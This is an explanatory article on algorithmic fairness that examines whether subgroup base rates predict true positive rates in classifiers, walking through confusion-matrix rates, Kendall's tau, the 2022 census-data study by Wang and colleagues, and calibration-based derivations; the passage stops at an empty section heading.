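# Do subgroup base rates predict subgroup true positive rates, and does this mean that models reify social hierarchies?

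## What are base rates, true positive rates and subgroup rankings?

Algorithmic fairness is a field of machine learning research that studies how the errors and decisions of predictive models affect different groups of people. Much of it concerns binary classifiers, which sort people into two classes, such as borrowers who will repay a loan and those who will not. To check a classifier for unfairness, researchers usually measure how much an error rate differs between groups.

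When there are many groups, they can be ranked by true positive rate. *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning* (Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky, 2022) found that this ranking often matched the ranking by base rate, which is how common the outcome is in each group's data. The paper proposed the match as a sign that a model reifies a social hierarchy, meaning that it treats a socially produced ordering of groups as a natural fact and helps it persist. Base rates and true positive rates measure different things, so judging this proposal requires some care with definitions.

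### Labels, scores and thresholds

A dataset for training a classifier contains features of each person, such as income, education and past debts, and a label *Y*, which is 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it did not. People with *Y* = 1 are called positives. Labels vary in how reliably they record the outcome. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) treats on-time repayment of a loan as an objective label, because the bank can see whether the borrower repaid, but advises caution when the label is a past human judgement, such as a hiring decision. In criminal justice, the label "reoffended" typically means that police arrested the person again.

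Most classifiers first produce a score, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that *Y* = 1. Someone then has to choose a threshold, the cutoff that turns scores into predictions. Everyone who scores above it gets the predicted class *Ŷ* = 1, and everyone else gets *Ŷ* = 0. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* gives the example of a spam filter that scores an email at 0.75. The email goes to the spam folder only if the threshold is below 0.75.

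### The confusion matrix

Suppose a lender tests a model on 100 past borrowers from a group P, so that it already knows who repaid. (The numbers here are invented.) A confusion matrix sorts the borrowers by what they did and by what the model predicted:

| | Model would approve | Model would reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaid (*Y* = 1) | 40 true positives | 10 false negatives | 50 |
| Defaulted (*Y* = 0) | 15 false positives | 35 true negatives | 50 |
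| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

Five rates follow from these counts.

| Rate | Definition | In group P |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | share of the group that has the positive label, P(*Y* = 1 \| group) | 50/100 = 0.50 |
| True positive rate (TPR) | share of the group's actual positives that the model classifies as positive | 40/50 = 0.80 |
| False positive rate (FPR) | share of the group's actual negatives that the model classifies as positive | 15/50 = 0.30 |
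| Positive predictive value (PPV) | share of the people classified as positive who really are positive | 40/55 = 0.73 |
| Selection rate | share of the whole group that the model classifies as positive | 55/100 = 0.55 |

The base rate comes from the row totals alone, so it would be 0.50 whatever model the lender used. The TPR also depends on the model's predictions, so it can change if the lender retrains the model or moves the threshold.

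The TPR also uses only the top row of the matrix. It conditions on the true label, which means that the people who defaulted drop out of the calculation and it makes no difference how many of them there are. Selection rate and PPV are not like this. Take a second group of 100 borrowers of whom only 20 repaid, and suppose the model has the same TPR (0.80) and FPR (0.30) there. It approves 16 of the 20 who repaid and 24 of the 80 who defaulted. The selection rate is now 0.40 instead of 0.55, and the PPV has dropped from 0.73 to 0.40, although the model recognises repayers and defaulters exactly as well as before. With *p* for the base rate, the algebra is

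selection rate = *p* · TPR + (1 − *p*) · FPR

PPV = *p* · TPR / selection rate

and *p* appears in both formulas. It does not appear in the definition of the TPR.

Doctors make the same distinction but call the base rate prevalence and the TPR sensitivity. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* advises readers to treat sensitivity as a stable property of a test and to expect PPV to rise and fall with prevalence. It adds that features of the study or population can make sensitivity vary with prevalence in practice.

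Two groups can therefore have very different base rates and the same TPR. Bargh and colleagues give a hypothetical mortgage lender whose experienced workers repay on time at a rate of 0.33 and whose young workers do so at a rate of 0.10. In one version of the example, the classifier has a TPR of 0.7 and an FPR of 0.3 in both groups. A perfect classifier has a TPR of 1 in every group, whatever the base rates are. So if TPRs correlate with base rates across many subgroups, something in the data or the training must produce the correlation, because it doesn't follow from the definitions.

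The rates are not wholly free of one another, though. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, links them in one equation, which in the notation used here reads

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) · (1 − PPV)/PPV · TPR

If two groups differ in *p* and a model has the same PPV in both, it cannot also have the same FPR and the same TPR in both, unless it makes no false positives or no true positives. The TPRs can still be equal if the FPRs differ. For example, the second group of borrowers could have group P's PPV of 0.73 and its TPR of 0.80, but only if the second group's FPR were 0.075 instead of 0.30.

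### Calibration and the soft true positive rate

Some properties of a score, such as calibration, don't depend on a threshold. A score is calibrated if, within each group, a share *p* of the people scored *p* have the positive label. For example, 70% of the borrowers in group P who score 0.7 should repay, and the same should hold in every other group. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, explain that without calibration, the same score would mean different things for different groups, and a decision-maker would have a reason to treat people with equal scores differently. Calibration concerns how often people with a given score have the positive label, while the TPR measures how often the model predicts positive for people who have that label, so a score can do well on one and badly on the other.

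The soft TPR is the average score among a group's actual positives. If four borrowers repaid and had scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, their soft TPR is 0.65. With a threshold of 0.5, their ordinary TPR is 0.75, because three of the four scores are above the threshold. Wang and colleagues used the soft TPR, reasoning that fairness measures are very sensitive to the choice of threshold. Kleinberg and colleagues call equal soft TPRs across groups "balance for the positive class".

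### Equal opportunity

Equal opportunity is the fairness criterion built on the TPR. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced it for two groups, *A* = 0 and *A* = 1:

P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = 0, *Y* = 1) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = 1, *Y* = 1)

In lending, equal opportunity requires that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one, whichever group they belong to. It does not restrict how lenders treat people who would default. Equalized odds, a stricter criterion from the same paper, also requires equal false positive rates across groups. Hardt and colleagues preferred both criteria to demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates, partly because demographic parity rules out even a perfect classifier when base rates differ.

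Models rarely meet equal opportunity exactly, so researchers measure how far they are from it. With more than two groups, a common measure is the max TPR difference, which is the highest group TPR minus the lowest.

### Subgroups and their intersections

A subgroup is a set of people who share one or more demographic attributes. An intersectional subgroup combines at least two, as in "married women with a disability". The idea comes from Kimberlé Crenshaw, a legal scholar who showed that Black women face discrimination beyond what they would face for being Black or for being women. There are 2<sup>*m*</sup> subgroups for *m* yes-or-no attributes, so three attributes make eight subgroups and five make 32. Each new attribute also leaves fewer people in each subgroup, so the rates become noisier.

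A model can have equal TPRs across the groups of each attribute but unequal TPRs across their combinations. Suppose a lender has equally many repaying applicants in four subgroups, and its model has a TPR of 0.9 for married women and unmarried men, but 0.5 for unmarried women and married men. The TPR is then 0.7 for women, for men, for married people and for unmarried people. Separate audits of sex and marital status would find no TPR gap, yet the max TPR difference across the four subgroups is 0.4. *Deep Fair Learning* (2025) makes the general point that equal TPRs on each attribute separately do not bound the gap between intersections.

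### Comparing two rankings

The max TPR difference depends only on the groups with the highest and lowest TPRs. It does not show whether groups with high TPRs also have high base rates. Testing this requires a measure of rank agreement, and the usual choice here is Kendall's tau, which Maurice Kendall developed in 1938.

Take four groups, P, Q, R and S, with these base rates and some invented TPRs:

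| Group | Base rate | TPR |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| Q | 0.4 | 0.70 |
| R | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| S | 0.2 | 0.60 |

Kendall's tau goes through the groups two at a time. A pair is concordant if the group with the higher base rate also has the higher TPR, and discordant if it has the lower one. Four groups make six pairs. P has a higher base rate and a higher TPR than each of the other three, which gives three concordant pairs. Q and S are concordant, and so are R and S. Q and R are discordant, because Q has the higher base rate and R the higher TPR. Then

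tau = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs = (5 − 1) / 6 ≈ 0.67

Tau is 1 when the two orders are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and 0 on average when they are unrelated. A tied pair counts as neither concordant nor discordant, so a model that satisfied equal opportunity exactly would get a tau of 0 by this formula, because all its pairs would be tied.

A high tau is weak evidence with only four groups, which can be ranked in 24 ways. One ranking matches the base-rate order exactly and three others have a single discordant pair, so a random ranking would have a tau of 0.67 or higher one time in six. With eight groups there are 28 pairs, and a tau that high is much less likely to occur by chance.

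Tau also ignores the size of the gaps between TPRs. If the TPRs of P, Q, R and S were 0.710, 0.700, 0.705 and 0.690, the max TPR difference would shrink from 0.20 to 0.02 while tau stayed at 0.67. Readers need the TPRs alongside tau to judge whether the differences behind the order matter to the people in the groups.

### When a high true positive rate is good for a group

In statistics, a "positive" outcome can be good or bad. DS100's *From Probabilities to Classification* points out that the word comes from disease testing, where a positive result is usually bad news. When Hardt and colleagues defined equal opportunity, they had in mind an "advantaged" outcome, such as college admission or a promotion. If the positive label is desirable, a high TPR benefits a group because more of its deserving members receive that outcome. When the label is re-arrest and a positive prediction can lead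 a court to deny bail, a high TPR is a burden.

Whether a high TPR is good for a group depends more on the decision that follows the prediction than on the outcome being predicted. *Case Study* (2020) describes a project that predicted who would commit further misdemeanours in order to offer those people social services. A false positive wastes some staff time but does little harm, while a false negative misses someone who could have used the help. A high TPR is therefore good for a group here, even though the label is unwelcome. *Aequitas* (2018), a toolkit for auditing models, recommends comparing false negatives across groups when an intervention is assistive and false positives when it is punitive.

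The COMPAS risk score, which American courts have used to estimate whether defendants will reoffend, shows that the choice of positive label can determine which group ranks first. In the Florida data that Chouldechova analysed, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. Black defendants also had a higher FPR and a lower false negative rate, and hence a higher TPR. They therefore rank first on both base rate and TPR, but they are also the group more exposed to detention and longer sentences. An analyst could equally well have coded "did not reoffend" as the positive label. The base rates would then be 49% for Black defendants and 61% for white defendants, the TPR would equal the original 1 − FPR, and white defendants would rank first on both measures.

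In this case the rankings still match after the recoding, but in others they may not. Comparing base rates with TPRs after reversing the label is equivalent to comparing the original base rates with the original FPRs, and with more than two groups the second tau can be quite different from the first.

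## What did the study that raised the question find?

Wang and colleagues' paper covers three decisions in a machine learning project: which identities to record, how to train on subgroups that contain few people, and how to evaluate many subgroups at once. The comparison of rankings is in the part on evaluation. They presented the paper in June 2022 at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. Their models were small, and the fairness algorithms they tested came out between 2018 and 2020, so the results reflect the tools of that period applied to tables of survey data.

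### Five prediction tasks from census data

The data come from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every year. Other researchers had already turned the survey into five prediction tasks:

| Task | Positive label (*Y* = 1) |
|---|---|
| ACSIncome | earns more than $50,000 a year |
| ACSPublicCoverage | has public health insurance (among people on low incomes) |
| ACSMobility | lived at the same address a year earlier (among young adults) |
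| ACSEmployment | has a job |
| ACSTravelTime | travels more than 20 minutes to work |

Wang and colleagues used the 2018 responses from California, which covered enough people without requiring too much computation. They preferred these tasks to the Adult Income dataset, which they thought fairness research relied on too much. They could also look up extra attributes for each person in the survey, such as marital status and detailed racial categories.

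The researchers assumed that the positive label was the desirable one in every task, but acknowledged that this does not always fit. A long commute, for example, is not usually a benefit, so they had to imagine that people predicted to have one would receive a travel stipend.

In the public coverage task, subgroups with a disability probably have high base rates, because disability is one way to qualify for Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. If so, the subgroups with the highest base rates rank there partly because they need more help, and a model that reproduced the base-rate order would not be putting the most privileged people first.

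### The baseline and the five fairness algorithms

The baseline model was a neural network with three fully connected layers and 30 neurons in each hidden layer. Its inputs included each person's demographic attributes, which makes it a group-aware model. Two people with the same job, education and working hours could therefore get different scores if they belonged to different subgroups. Wang and colleagues assumed that training should include identities, and did not compare the network with a group-blind version.

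They then tested five algorithms that try to make a model fairer, under these abbreviations:

- RWT changes how much each training example counts, so that the trained model comes closer to treating the groups equally.
- RDC replaces the fairness requirement with a sequence of ordinary classification problems in which some errors cost more than others.
- LOS adds a penalty for unfairness between intersectional subgroups to the loss, the quantity that training minimises.
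- GRP trains several models and combines them by probability.
- GRY sets up a game between two players, a learner that fits a classifier and an auditor that searches for the subgroup with the worst violation, and raises the cost of errors on that subgroup in the next round.

RWT and RDC were not designed for intersections, so the researchers treated each combination of attributes, such as Black women, as a single category. Unlike the other methods, GRP and GRY use linear models instead of the neural network, and they weight each group's unfairness by the group's size, so small subgroups have less influence on training. Any difference between the results of GRY and RWT may therefore come from the type of model or the weighting rather than the general approach to fairness.

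### What the tuning rewarded

The researchers ran every algorithm five times, with a new random seed and a new division of the data into training, validation and test sets each time. They did not apply a threshold, so every TPR in their results is a soft TPR. They measured accuracy in the same spirit. With *y* for a person's label and *s* for the person's score,

soft accuracy = average of *y* · *s* + (1 − *y*) · (1 − *s*)

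which is the average probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. A high earner with a score of 0.8 contributes 0.8, and a low earner with a score of 0.3 contributes 0.7.

Each algorithm has hyperparameters, settings that someone must choose before training, such as the strength of a fairness penalty. Wang and colleagues chose the settings that maximised the geometric mean of soft accuracy and one minus the max TPR difference:

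√(soft accuracy × (1 − max TPR difference))

Suppose one setting has a soft accuracy of 0.75 and a max TPR difference of 0.139, which gives it a value of 0.80 on this formula. Another setting with a difference of only 0.028 would reach the same value with a soft accuracy of 0.66. (The accuracies are invented.) The formula can therefore favour a setting that narrows the gap but is considerably less accurate.

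The formula does not account for how the subgroups rank by TPR. Two settings with equal accuracy and equal gaps get the same value, even if the subgroup with the lowest base rate has the lowest TPR under one and the highest under the other. The experiments therefore show what happens to the order when researchers set the algorithms to shrink the gap without specifying an order.

### The complaint about max difference

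Wang and colleagues introduced the rank comparison because they were dissatisfied with the usual summaries of fairness. One common approach compares each group with the whole population. This tends to give minority groups the largest deviations, because the majority has the most influence on the population average. The other approach compares pairs of groups and reports only the largest gap, which leaves out the TPRs of the groups in between.

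Their example has three groups. In one scenario the TPRs are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8, and in another they are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.8. The max TPR difference is 0.7 in both, although the middle group is much better off in the second. The ratio of the lowest subgroup value to the highest, a standard measure described in *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (2023), has the same weakness. It is 0.125 in both scenarios.

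Rank agreement does not distinguish the two scenarios either. The three groups are in the same order in both, so Kendall's tau with any set of base rates would be the same. In a footnote, Wang and colleagues mention the option of adding up all the pairwise gaps, but with three groups that sum is always twice the largest gap, so it is 1.4 in both scenarios. Only the full list of TPRs, or a summary that gives large gaps extra weight, would distinguish them.

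Rank agreement is better suited to another of their objections. Wang and colleagues point out that max difference would stay the same if someone swapped the labels of Black women and white men, which is odd for a measure used to study historical disadvantage. In the invented example above, group P had the highest base rate and TPR, and group S had the lowest of both. If P and S exchanged TPRs, the max TPR difference would still be 0.20, but tau would fall from 0.67 to −1.

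This works only because the base rates stay fixed. If P and S exchanged base rates as well, tau would be 0.67 again. The measure reflects history only through the base rates, so it can detect a social hierarchy only in tasks where the base rates follow one.

### Four subgroups and one income task

The clearest results come from the income task with four subgroups: Black women, Black men, white women and white men. The paper calls the subgroup with the lowest base rate Group A and the one with the highest Group B. Wang and colleagues ranked the four subgroups by true positive rate for each algorithm, with 1 as the highest, and averaged the ranks over the five runs.

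| Algorithm | Average rank of Group A (lowest base rate) | Average rank of Group B (highest base rate) | Max TPR difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4.0 | 1.0 | 13.9 ± 2.9 |
| GRP | 4.0 | 1.0 | 18.2 ± 1.2 |
| GRY | 4.0 | 1.0 | 6.7 ± 1.1 |
| LOS | 3.6 | 1.0 | 4.7 ± 1.8 |
| RDC | 3.0 | 1.4 | 3.0 ± 1.2 |
| RWT | 3.0 | 1.6 | 2.8 ± 0.4 |

Under the baseline, Group A had an average rank of 4.0, meaning it came last in all five runs, and Group B had an average rank of 1.0, meaning it came first in all five. Among people who actually earned more than $50,000, the average score was 13.9 points higher in Group B than in Group A.

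GRY best illustrates the paper's argument. It cut the gap by about half, to 6.7 points, but Group A was still last and Group B still first in every run. Someone who looked only at the gap would see an improvement and miss that the same two subgroups remained at the two ends. GRP produced a larger gap than the baseline and left the order unchanged.

The evidence is weaker for RWT and RDC, which removed about four-fifths of the gap. Group A's average rank rose to 3.0 under both, and Group B no longer came first every time. If the order were random, each subgroup's expected rank would be 2.5, and an average over five runs would often fall anywhere between 2 and 3. Group A's rank is therefore hard to distinguish from chance, although Group B's ranks of 1.6 and 1.4 are further from 2.5. Group B still ranked above Group A on average under all six algorithms, as Wang and colleagues stress, but the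 order was much less consistent where the gap was smallest.

The researchers noticed this connection themselves and argued that it did not make either measure redundant. The results for GRY and LOS partly support this argument. LOS had the smaller gap, 4.7 points compared with 6.7 for GRY, and Group B ranked first in every run under both.

Another experiment in the paper is relevant to where the gap might come from. The researchers tested whether a model needs training data from Black women to predict well for them. They measured predictive performance with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative. They found no difference in predictivity between the subgroups for income, but for travel time they found one specific to the intersection of race and sex.

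AUC depends only on the order of the scores within a subgroup, while the soft TPR depends on how high the scores are. A model can rank the members of a subgroup well and still give them all lower scores than it gives members of another subgroup. The TPR gap in the income task is therefore compatible with a model that has learned patterns that hold about equally well for everyone.

### More subgroups and more tasks

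Comparing only the top and bottom subgroups becomes less informative as the number of subgroups grows, so the next experiment compared the full rankings of subgroups. For each algorithm, Wang and colleagues calculated Kendall's tau between the subgroups' base rates in the data and their TPRs after training. For each of the five runs, they also calculated a p-value, the probability of agreement at least that strong if the two rankings were unrelated. They combined the five p-values using Fisher's combined probability test, which assumes independent results, but the runs drew on the same survey responses. Their figure shows a tau only where the combined p-value is below 0.05.

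The researchers first varied the attributes that defined the subgroups on the income task. They used race and disability, then marital status and sex, and then marital status, sex and disability. Agreement was strongest for marital status and sex. They then kept marital status, sex and disability as the attributes and compared the income, public coverage and mobility tasks. Agreement was weakest for mobility.

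In the second comparison, the attributes stayed the same while the outcome changed, and TPRs followed base rates more closely in some of the three tasks than in others. Using demographic attributes is therefore not enough to make TPRs follow base rates. The strength of the agreement must also depend on the task, for instance on how far apart the base rates are or how well the other features predict the label.

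Agreement also differed between algorithms and was generally lower for RWT and RDC than for GRP and GRY. Wang and colleagues describe RWT and RDC as less likely to reify the underlying rankings, but GRP and GRY are also the two algorithms with linear models and size-based weights, and the experiment does not separate these explanations.

For the income task with subgroups defined by race and disability, the paper compares the max TPR difference with tau, which measures how closely the ranking of subgroups by base rate matches their ranking by TPR. The correlation between base rates and TPRs was statistically significant for five of the six algorithms, counting the baseline as one of the six. GRY had the smallest max TPR difference, while RWT had the lowest tau, so the choice between them depends on whether the goal is to reduce the gap or to weaken the link with base rates. According to the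 paper, someone who knows the application has to make that choice.

With the four subgroups of race and sex, RWT had the smallest gap and GRY's was more than twice as large. With subgroups of race and disability, a different algorithm had the smallest gap, although the task was still to predict income. A claim that one of these algorithms is fairer than another therefore holds only for a particular choice of subgroups. The researchers found something similar when they divided "Asian Pacific Islander" into finer groups such as Hmong, Japanese and Cambodian. Which algorithm did best depended on the level of detail, in a way that was hard to predict. They recommend evaluating on the finest categories in the data, but leave aside the problem of noise in small subgroups.

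### What the researchers inferred

Wang and colleagues interpreted tau as a measure of how far a model upholds a social hierarchy. They wrote that the higher the correlation, "the more we are reifying a particular hierarchy of subgroups". They added that such a model entrenches the disparities in the data.

They cared about the order of the groups, even when gaps are small, mainly because small disadvantages can accumulate. They drew on work by Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman about what happens when many institutions rely on similar algorithms. To use invented numbers, suppose a person has to pass five independent screenings, and each one passes 95% of qualified people in Group B but 92% in Group A. Then 77% of qualified people in Group B pass all five, compared with 66% in Group A, so the gap grows from 3 points to about 11. If Group A came first in some screenings and Group B in others,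 much of this difference would cancel out, which is why a consistent order matters on this argument.

The experiments did not measure any such accumulation. Each model predicted one outcome from one year of data, and nobody acted on the predictions. The experiments showed that the two rankings agreed, and the paper's claim about entrenchment is an inference from that agreement.

The researchers considered TPR a cautious choice of measure. It treats the labels as correct, so it does not penalize a model for predicting fewer positives in a group that has fewer. They pointed out that the order of the PPVs could match the order of the base rates perfectly even if all TPRs were equal, and they expected PPV to show much larger inequalities. The PPV formula given earlier confirms the first point, because when groups have the same TPR and the same non-zero FPR, the base rates alone determine the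 order of the PPVs. A perfect match between PPVs and base rates would therefore show very little about the model.

Wang and colleagues wanted to show that the pattern occurs with common algorithms and real data, and did not claim that it occurs everywhere. They called their choice of state and year somewhat arbitrary and said their results were not findings about society itself. They also noted that demographic categories are unstable, and that all three of them are computer scientists without a traditional social science background. They offered tau as a short summary to supplement max difference while developers are still comparing many versions of a model. They thought developers should report results for every subgroup before deployment.

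The introduction's claim of a high correlation between the two rankings "for the algorithms and datasets we consider" is broader than the results support. The paper studies five datasets, but it compares the rankings only for income, public coverage and mobility, not for employment or travel time.

### Whether anyone has repeated the measurement

There does not seem to be a direct replication. Later researchers have paid more attention to the complaint about max difference than to the correlation with base rates.

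In *Beyond Base Metric*, Monnier, George and colleagues (2026) found that the gap between the worst-off and best-off subgroups (max difference) was still the default summary four years later. They constructed four very different sets of subgroup TPRs that were equally unfair by this measure, because each had a minimum of 0.1 and a maximum of 0.9. They also trained seven standard models on the Adult dataset and estimated TPRs for ten subgroups defined by sex and race. A support vector classifier had the smallest max difference of the seven, but it was the most biased when they counted the pairs of subgroups whose gap exceeded a set tolerance. This disagreement between measures resembles the conflict between GRY and RWT.

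Monnier and colleagues could have calculated a tau between those ten TPRs and the base rates, but they compared the summary measures with one another instead. Their list of ways to summarise subgroup fairness does not include agreement with base rates.

*Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact* (2023) does use base rates, but in nearly the opposite way. It starts from the premise that nobody should expect identical error rates when base rates differ a lot. It treats a gap in FPR between a subgroup and everyone else as justified up to a chosen multiple of the gap in their base rates, and flags only the excess. The method can adjust TPR gaps in a similar way. Under this criterion, a model whose TPRs rose slightly with base rates could pass, even though its tau would be 1.

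The closest later measurement is in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026), which calculated rank correlations between FPR and TPR across racial groups for models that read chest X-rays. The paper's rationale was that a threshold that is low relative to a group's scores raises both rates. These correlations test whether groups with higher false positive rates also have higher true positive rates, but not whether either rate follows how common the disease is in each group.

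In *Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios*, Camp (2025) proved that groups with different base rates must have unequal TPRs when their scores meet certain conditions. In some cases, then, the gaps observed in the 2022 study would be unavoidable for any model whose scores meet those conditions.

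## Why would true positive rates follow base rates?

Any link between the TPR and the base rate has to come from how a model assigns scores, because the definition of the TPR does not involve the base rate. Training for accuracy tends to create this link. When the features leave someone's outcome uncertain, the most accurate score is close to the rate among similar people. If the outcome is common in a group, that rate is high, and its actual positives get high scores along with the rest of the group.

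Three derivations link a group's base rate to its true positive rate (TPR), each from different assumptions. The simplest assumes only calibration and explains the soft TPR, while the other two explain the ordinary TPR. The formulas below use *b* for a group's base rate and *p* for a person's score.

### What calibration implies for the soft true positive rate

In an invented example, a calibrated model gives five borrowers a score of 0.8 and five a score of 0.2. Four of the high scorers and one of the low scorers repay, so the base rate is 0.5. The average score among the five who repay is (4 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2)/5 = 0.68. This is higher than the group's average score of 0.5 because people with high scores are more likely to repay.

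The general formula follows the same reasoning. Someone with a calibrated score of *p* has a probability *p* of being a positive, so each score counts towards the positives' average in proportion to itself. With E for an average over the whole group,

soft TPR = E[*p*²] / E[*p*]

Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, proved this for the most accurate score possible, and the argument works for any calibrated score. The average of a calibrated score is the group's base rate, so E[*p*] = *b*. If *v* is the variance of the scores within the group, then E[*p*²] = *b*² + *v*, and

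soft TPR = *b* + *v*/*b*

For the ten borrowers, *v* is 0.09 and the formula gives 0.5 + 0.09/0.5 = 0.68, as before.

The first term is the base rate. A lender that knew nothing about individual borrowers could give all of them the group's base rate as a score. That score would be calibrated, and the soft TPR would be *b*. The second term is the improvement from telling borrowers apart.

It is hard to compare *v* across groups, because its largest possible value, *b*(1 − *b*), depends on the base rate. Dividing by that maximum gives a measure of separation that runs from 0 for a useless score to 1 for a perfect one:

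*D* = *v* / (*b*(1 − *b*))

*D* also has a more intuitive meaning. It equals the average score among the positives minus the average score among the negatives, which is 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36 for the ten borrowers. In terms of *D*, the soft TPR is

soft TPR = *b* + (1 − *b*)*D*

The table gives the result for three base rates and four levels of separation.

| Base rate | *D* = 0 | *D* = 0.3 | *D* = 0.8 | *D* = 1 |
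|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.86 | 1 |

If two groups have the same *D*, their soft TPRs differ by (1 − *D*) times the difference in their base rates. The group with the higher base rate therefore has the higher soft TPR unless the score is perfect. If *D* is the same in every group, ranking the groups by soft TPR gives the same order as ranking them by base rate, so Kendall's tau is 1. Better prediction narrows the gaps in soft TPR but doesn't change the order until the gaps disappear.

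According to the formula, if *D* were 0.3 in both the top and the bottom subgroup, a difference of about 20 points in their base rates would be enough to produce the baseline's 13.9-point gap in Wang and colleagues' income task. The formula also suggests why agreement might be weaker in some tasks. When base rates are close together, the predicted gaps are small, and sampling noise or slight differences in *D* can reverse the order.

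Calibration, one of the two assumptions, is often a by-product of ordinary training. Liu and colleagues proved that a score's calibration error is small whenever its loss is close to the lowest achievable. They also trained logistic regressions on the Adult dataset and found their scores close to calibrated for sex, race and combinations of the two. Omitting the group attribute from the inputs made calibration only slightly worse.

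Equal *D* is the stronger assumption, since nothing in training enforces it. But soft TPRs can follow base rates even if *D* differs somewhat between groups. A group with a base rate of 0.5 and a *D* of 0.3 has a soft TPR of 0.65, and a group with a base rate of 0.4 would need a *D* above about 0.42 to have a higher one.

### When positives look alike in every group

With a threshold, the TPR is the share of positives who score above the cutoff, so their average score no longer determines it. One way to proceed is to assume that people with the same label have the same mix of features in every group. Borrowers who repay then have the same mix of features in group P as in group S, as do borrowers who default, and the groups differ only in the proportion who repay.

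Suppose also that the model is group-aware and optimal, meaning that its score is the true probability of the positive label given a person's features and group. Bayes' rule then gives the odds of the positive label, *p*/(1 − *p*), as

odds = *b*/(1 − *b*) × (frequency of these features among positives) / (frequency of these features among negatives)

The fraction on the right is the same in every group, by assumption. The factor *b*/(1 − *b*) increases with the base rate. So a person with the same features gets a higher score in a group with a higher base rate.

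Any set of features that passes the threshold in group S also passes in group P. Since the positives have the same mix of features in both groups, at least as large a share of them passes in P as in S. This holds at every threshold and for any distribution of the features. The soft TPR is also higher in P, because every positive in P scores higher than a positive in S with the same features.

An example with a single feature *x*, such as a summary of credit history, shows how large the effect can be. Let *x* follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 1 for people who repay and on −1 for people who default. The frequency ratio in Bayes' rule is then *e*<sup>2*x*</sup>. Taking logarithms, with logit *b* for ln(*b*/(1 − *b*)), gives

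logit *p* = 2*x* + logit *b*

A score above 0.5 corresponds to a positive logit, so the lender approves everyone with *x* above −½ logit *b*. Repayers are centred on *x* = 1, and the share of them above the cutoff is

TPR = Φ(1 + ½ logit *b*)

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. These are the results for four groups with the base rates of P, Q, R and S:

| Group | Base rate | Cutoff on *x* | TPR | FPR |
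|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| Q | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| R | 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| S | 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.05 |

The threshold on the score is 0.5 for everybody, but borrowers in groups with lower base rates need a better credit history to reach it. A borrower with *x* = 0.3 would score 0.65 in P, 0.55 in Q, 0.44 in R and 0.31 in S, and would get a loan only in P or Q. A group-blind model would give this borrower the same score in all four groups.

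The AUC is 0.92 in every group, so the model separates repayers from defaulters equally well in each, but the TPRs differ by 22 points. Wang and colleagues found a similar combination in the income task.

Weaker features make the gap wider, because an optimal score then depends more on the base rate. If the two distributions of *x* are centred on *m* and −*m*, the formula becomes

TPR = Φ(*m* + logit *b* / 2*m*)

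and the base-rate term grows as *m* shrinks. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, ran a simulation of this kind with 20,000 people in two groups of equal size. The base rates were 50% and 30%, and the signal separated positives from negatives equally well in both groups. At a threshold of 0.5 the TPRs were 71.8% and 47.4%. That is a gap of 24 points, twice the gap of 12 between P and R, which have the same base rates but a stronger signal. Darapaneni and colleagues found that the groups' error rates differed at every threshold they plotted.

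### Why doctors treat sensitivity as independent of prevalence

These results seem to conflict with the standard medical view that sensitivity does not depend on prevalence. The difference is whether the score and threshold stay fixed. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) studies cases where base rates within groups change between training and deployment while other aspects of the data stay stable. If nobody changes the score or threshold, as in a laboratory test with a set cutoff, such a shift does not affect the TPR, because the positives still look the same and get the same scores. But if someone retrains the model on the new data, the scores will incorporate the new base rates and the TPRs will move with them.

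The distinction affects how researchers interpret gaps between subgroups. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) examines subgroups discovered in medical data. Across these subgroups, the share of cases positive for cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, ranged from 8% to 61%, and sensitivity (the true positive rate) ranged from 0.10 to 0.98. The paper calls sensitivity a "prevalence-independent" metric and takes its range as evidence that prevalence alone cannot explain the disparities.

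That evidence is weaker than it looks if the model's scores incorporated the base rates. If the features in the normal example were less informative, so that the AUC was 0.80 in every group, the TPR would be about 0.07 at a base rate of 0.08 and about 0.83 at a base rate of 0.61. Base rates alone could therefore produce most of a range as wide as the one in the paper. The AUCs support the paper's conclusion better, because they ranged from 0.67 to 0.89, whereas in this example they are the same in every group.

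The sensitivity and specificity of the same test can vary between populations, which doctors call the spectrum effect. One reason is that positives may look different in different populations, and so be easier to detect in some than in others. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* cites a review of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which found a statistically significant association between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity. Specificity fell by between 0.1% and 0.5% for each percentage point increase in prevalence, so the false positive rate rose with prevalence.

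### When the same features mean the same risk

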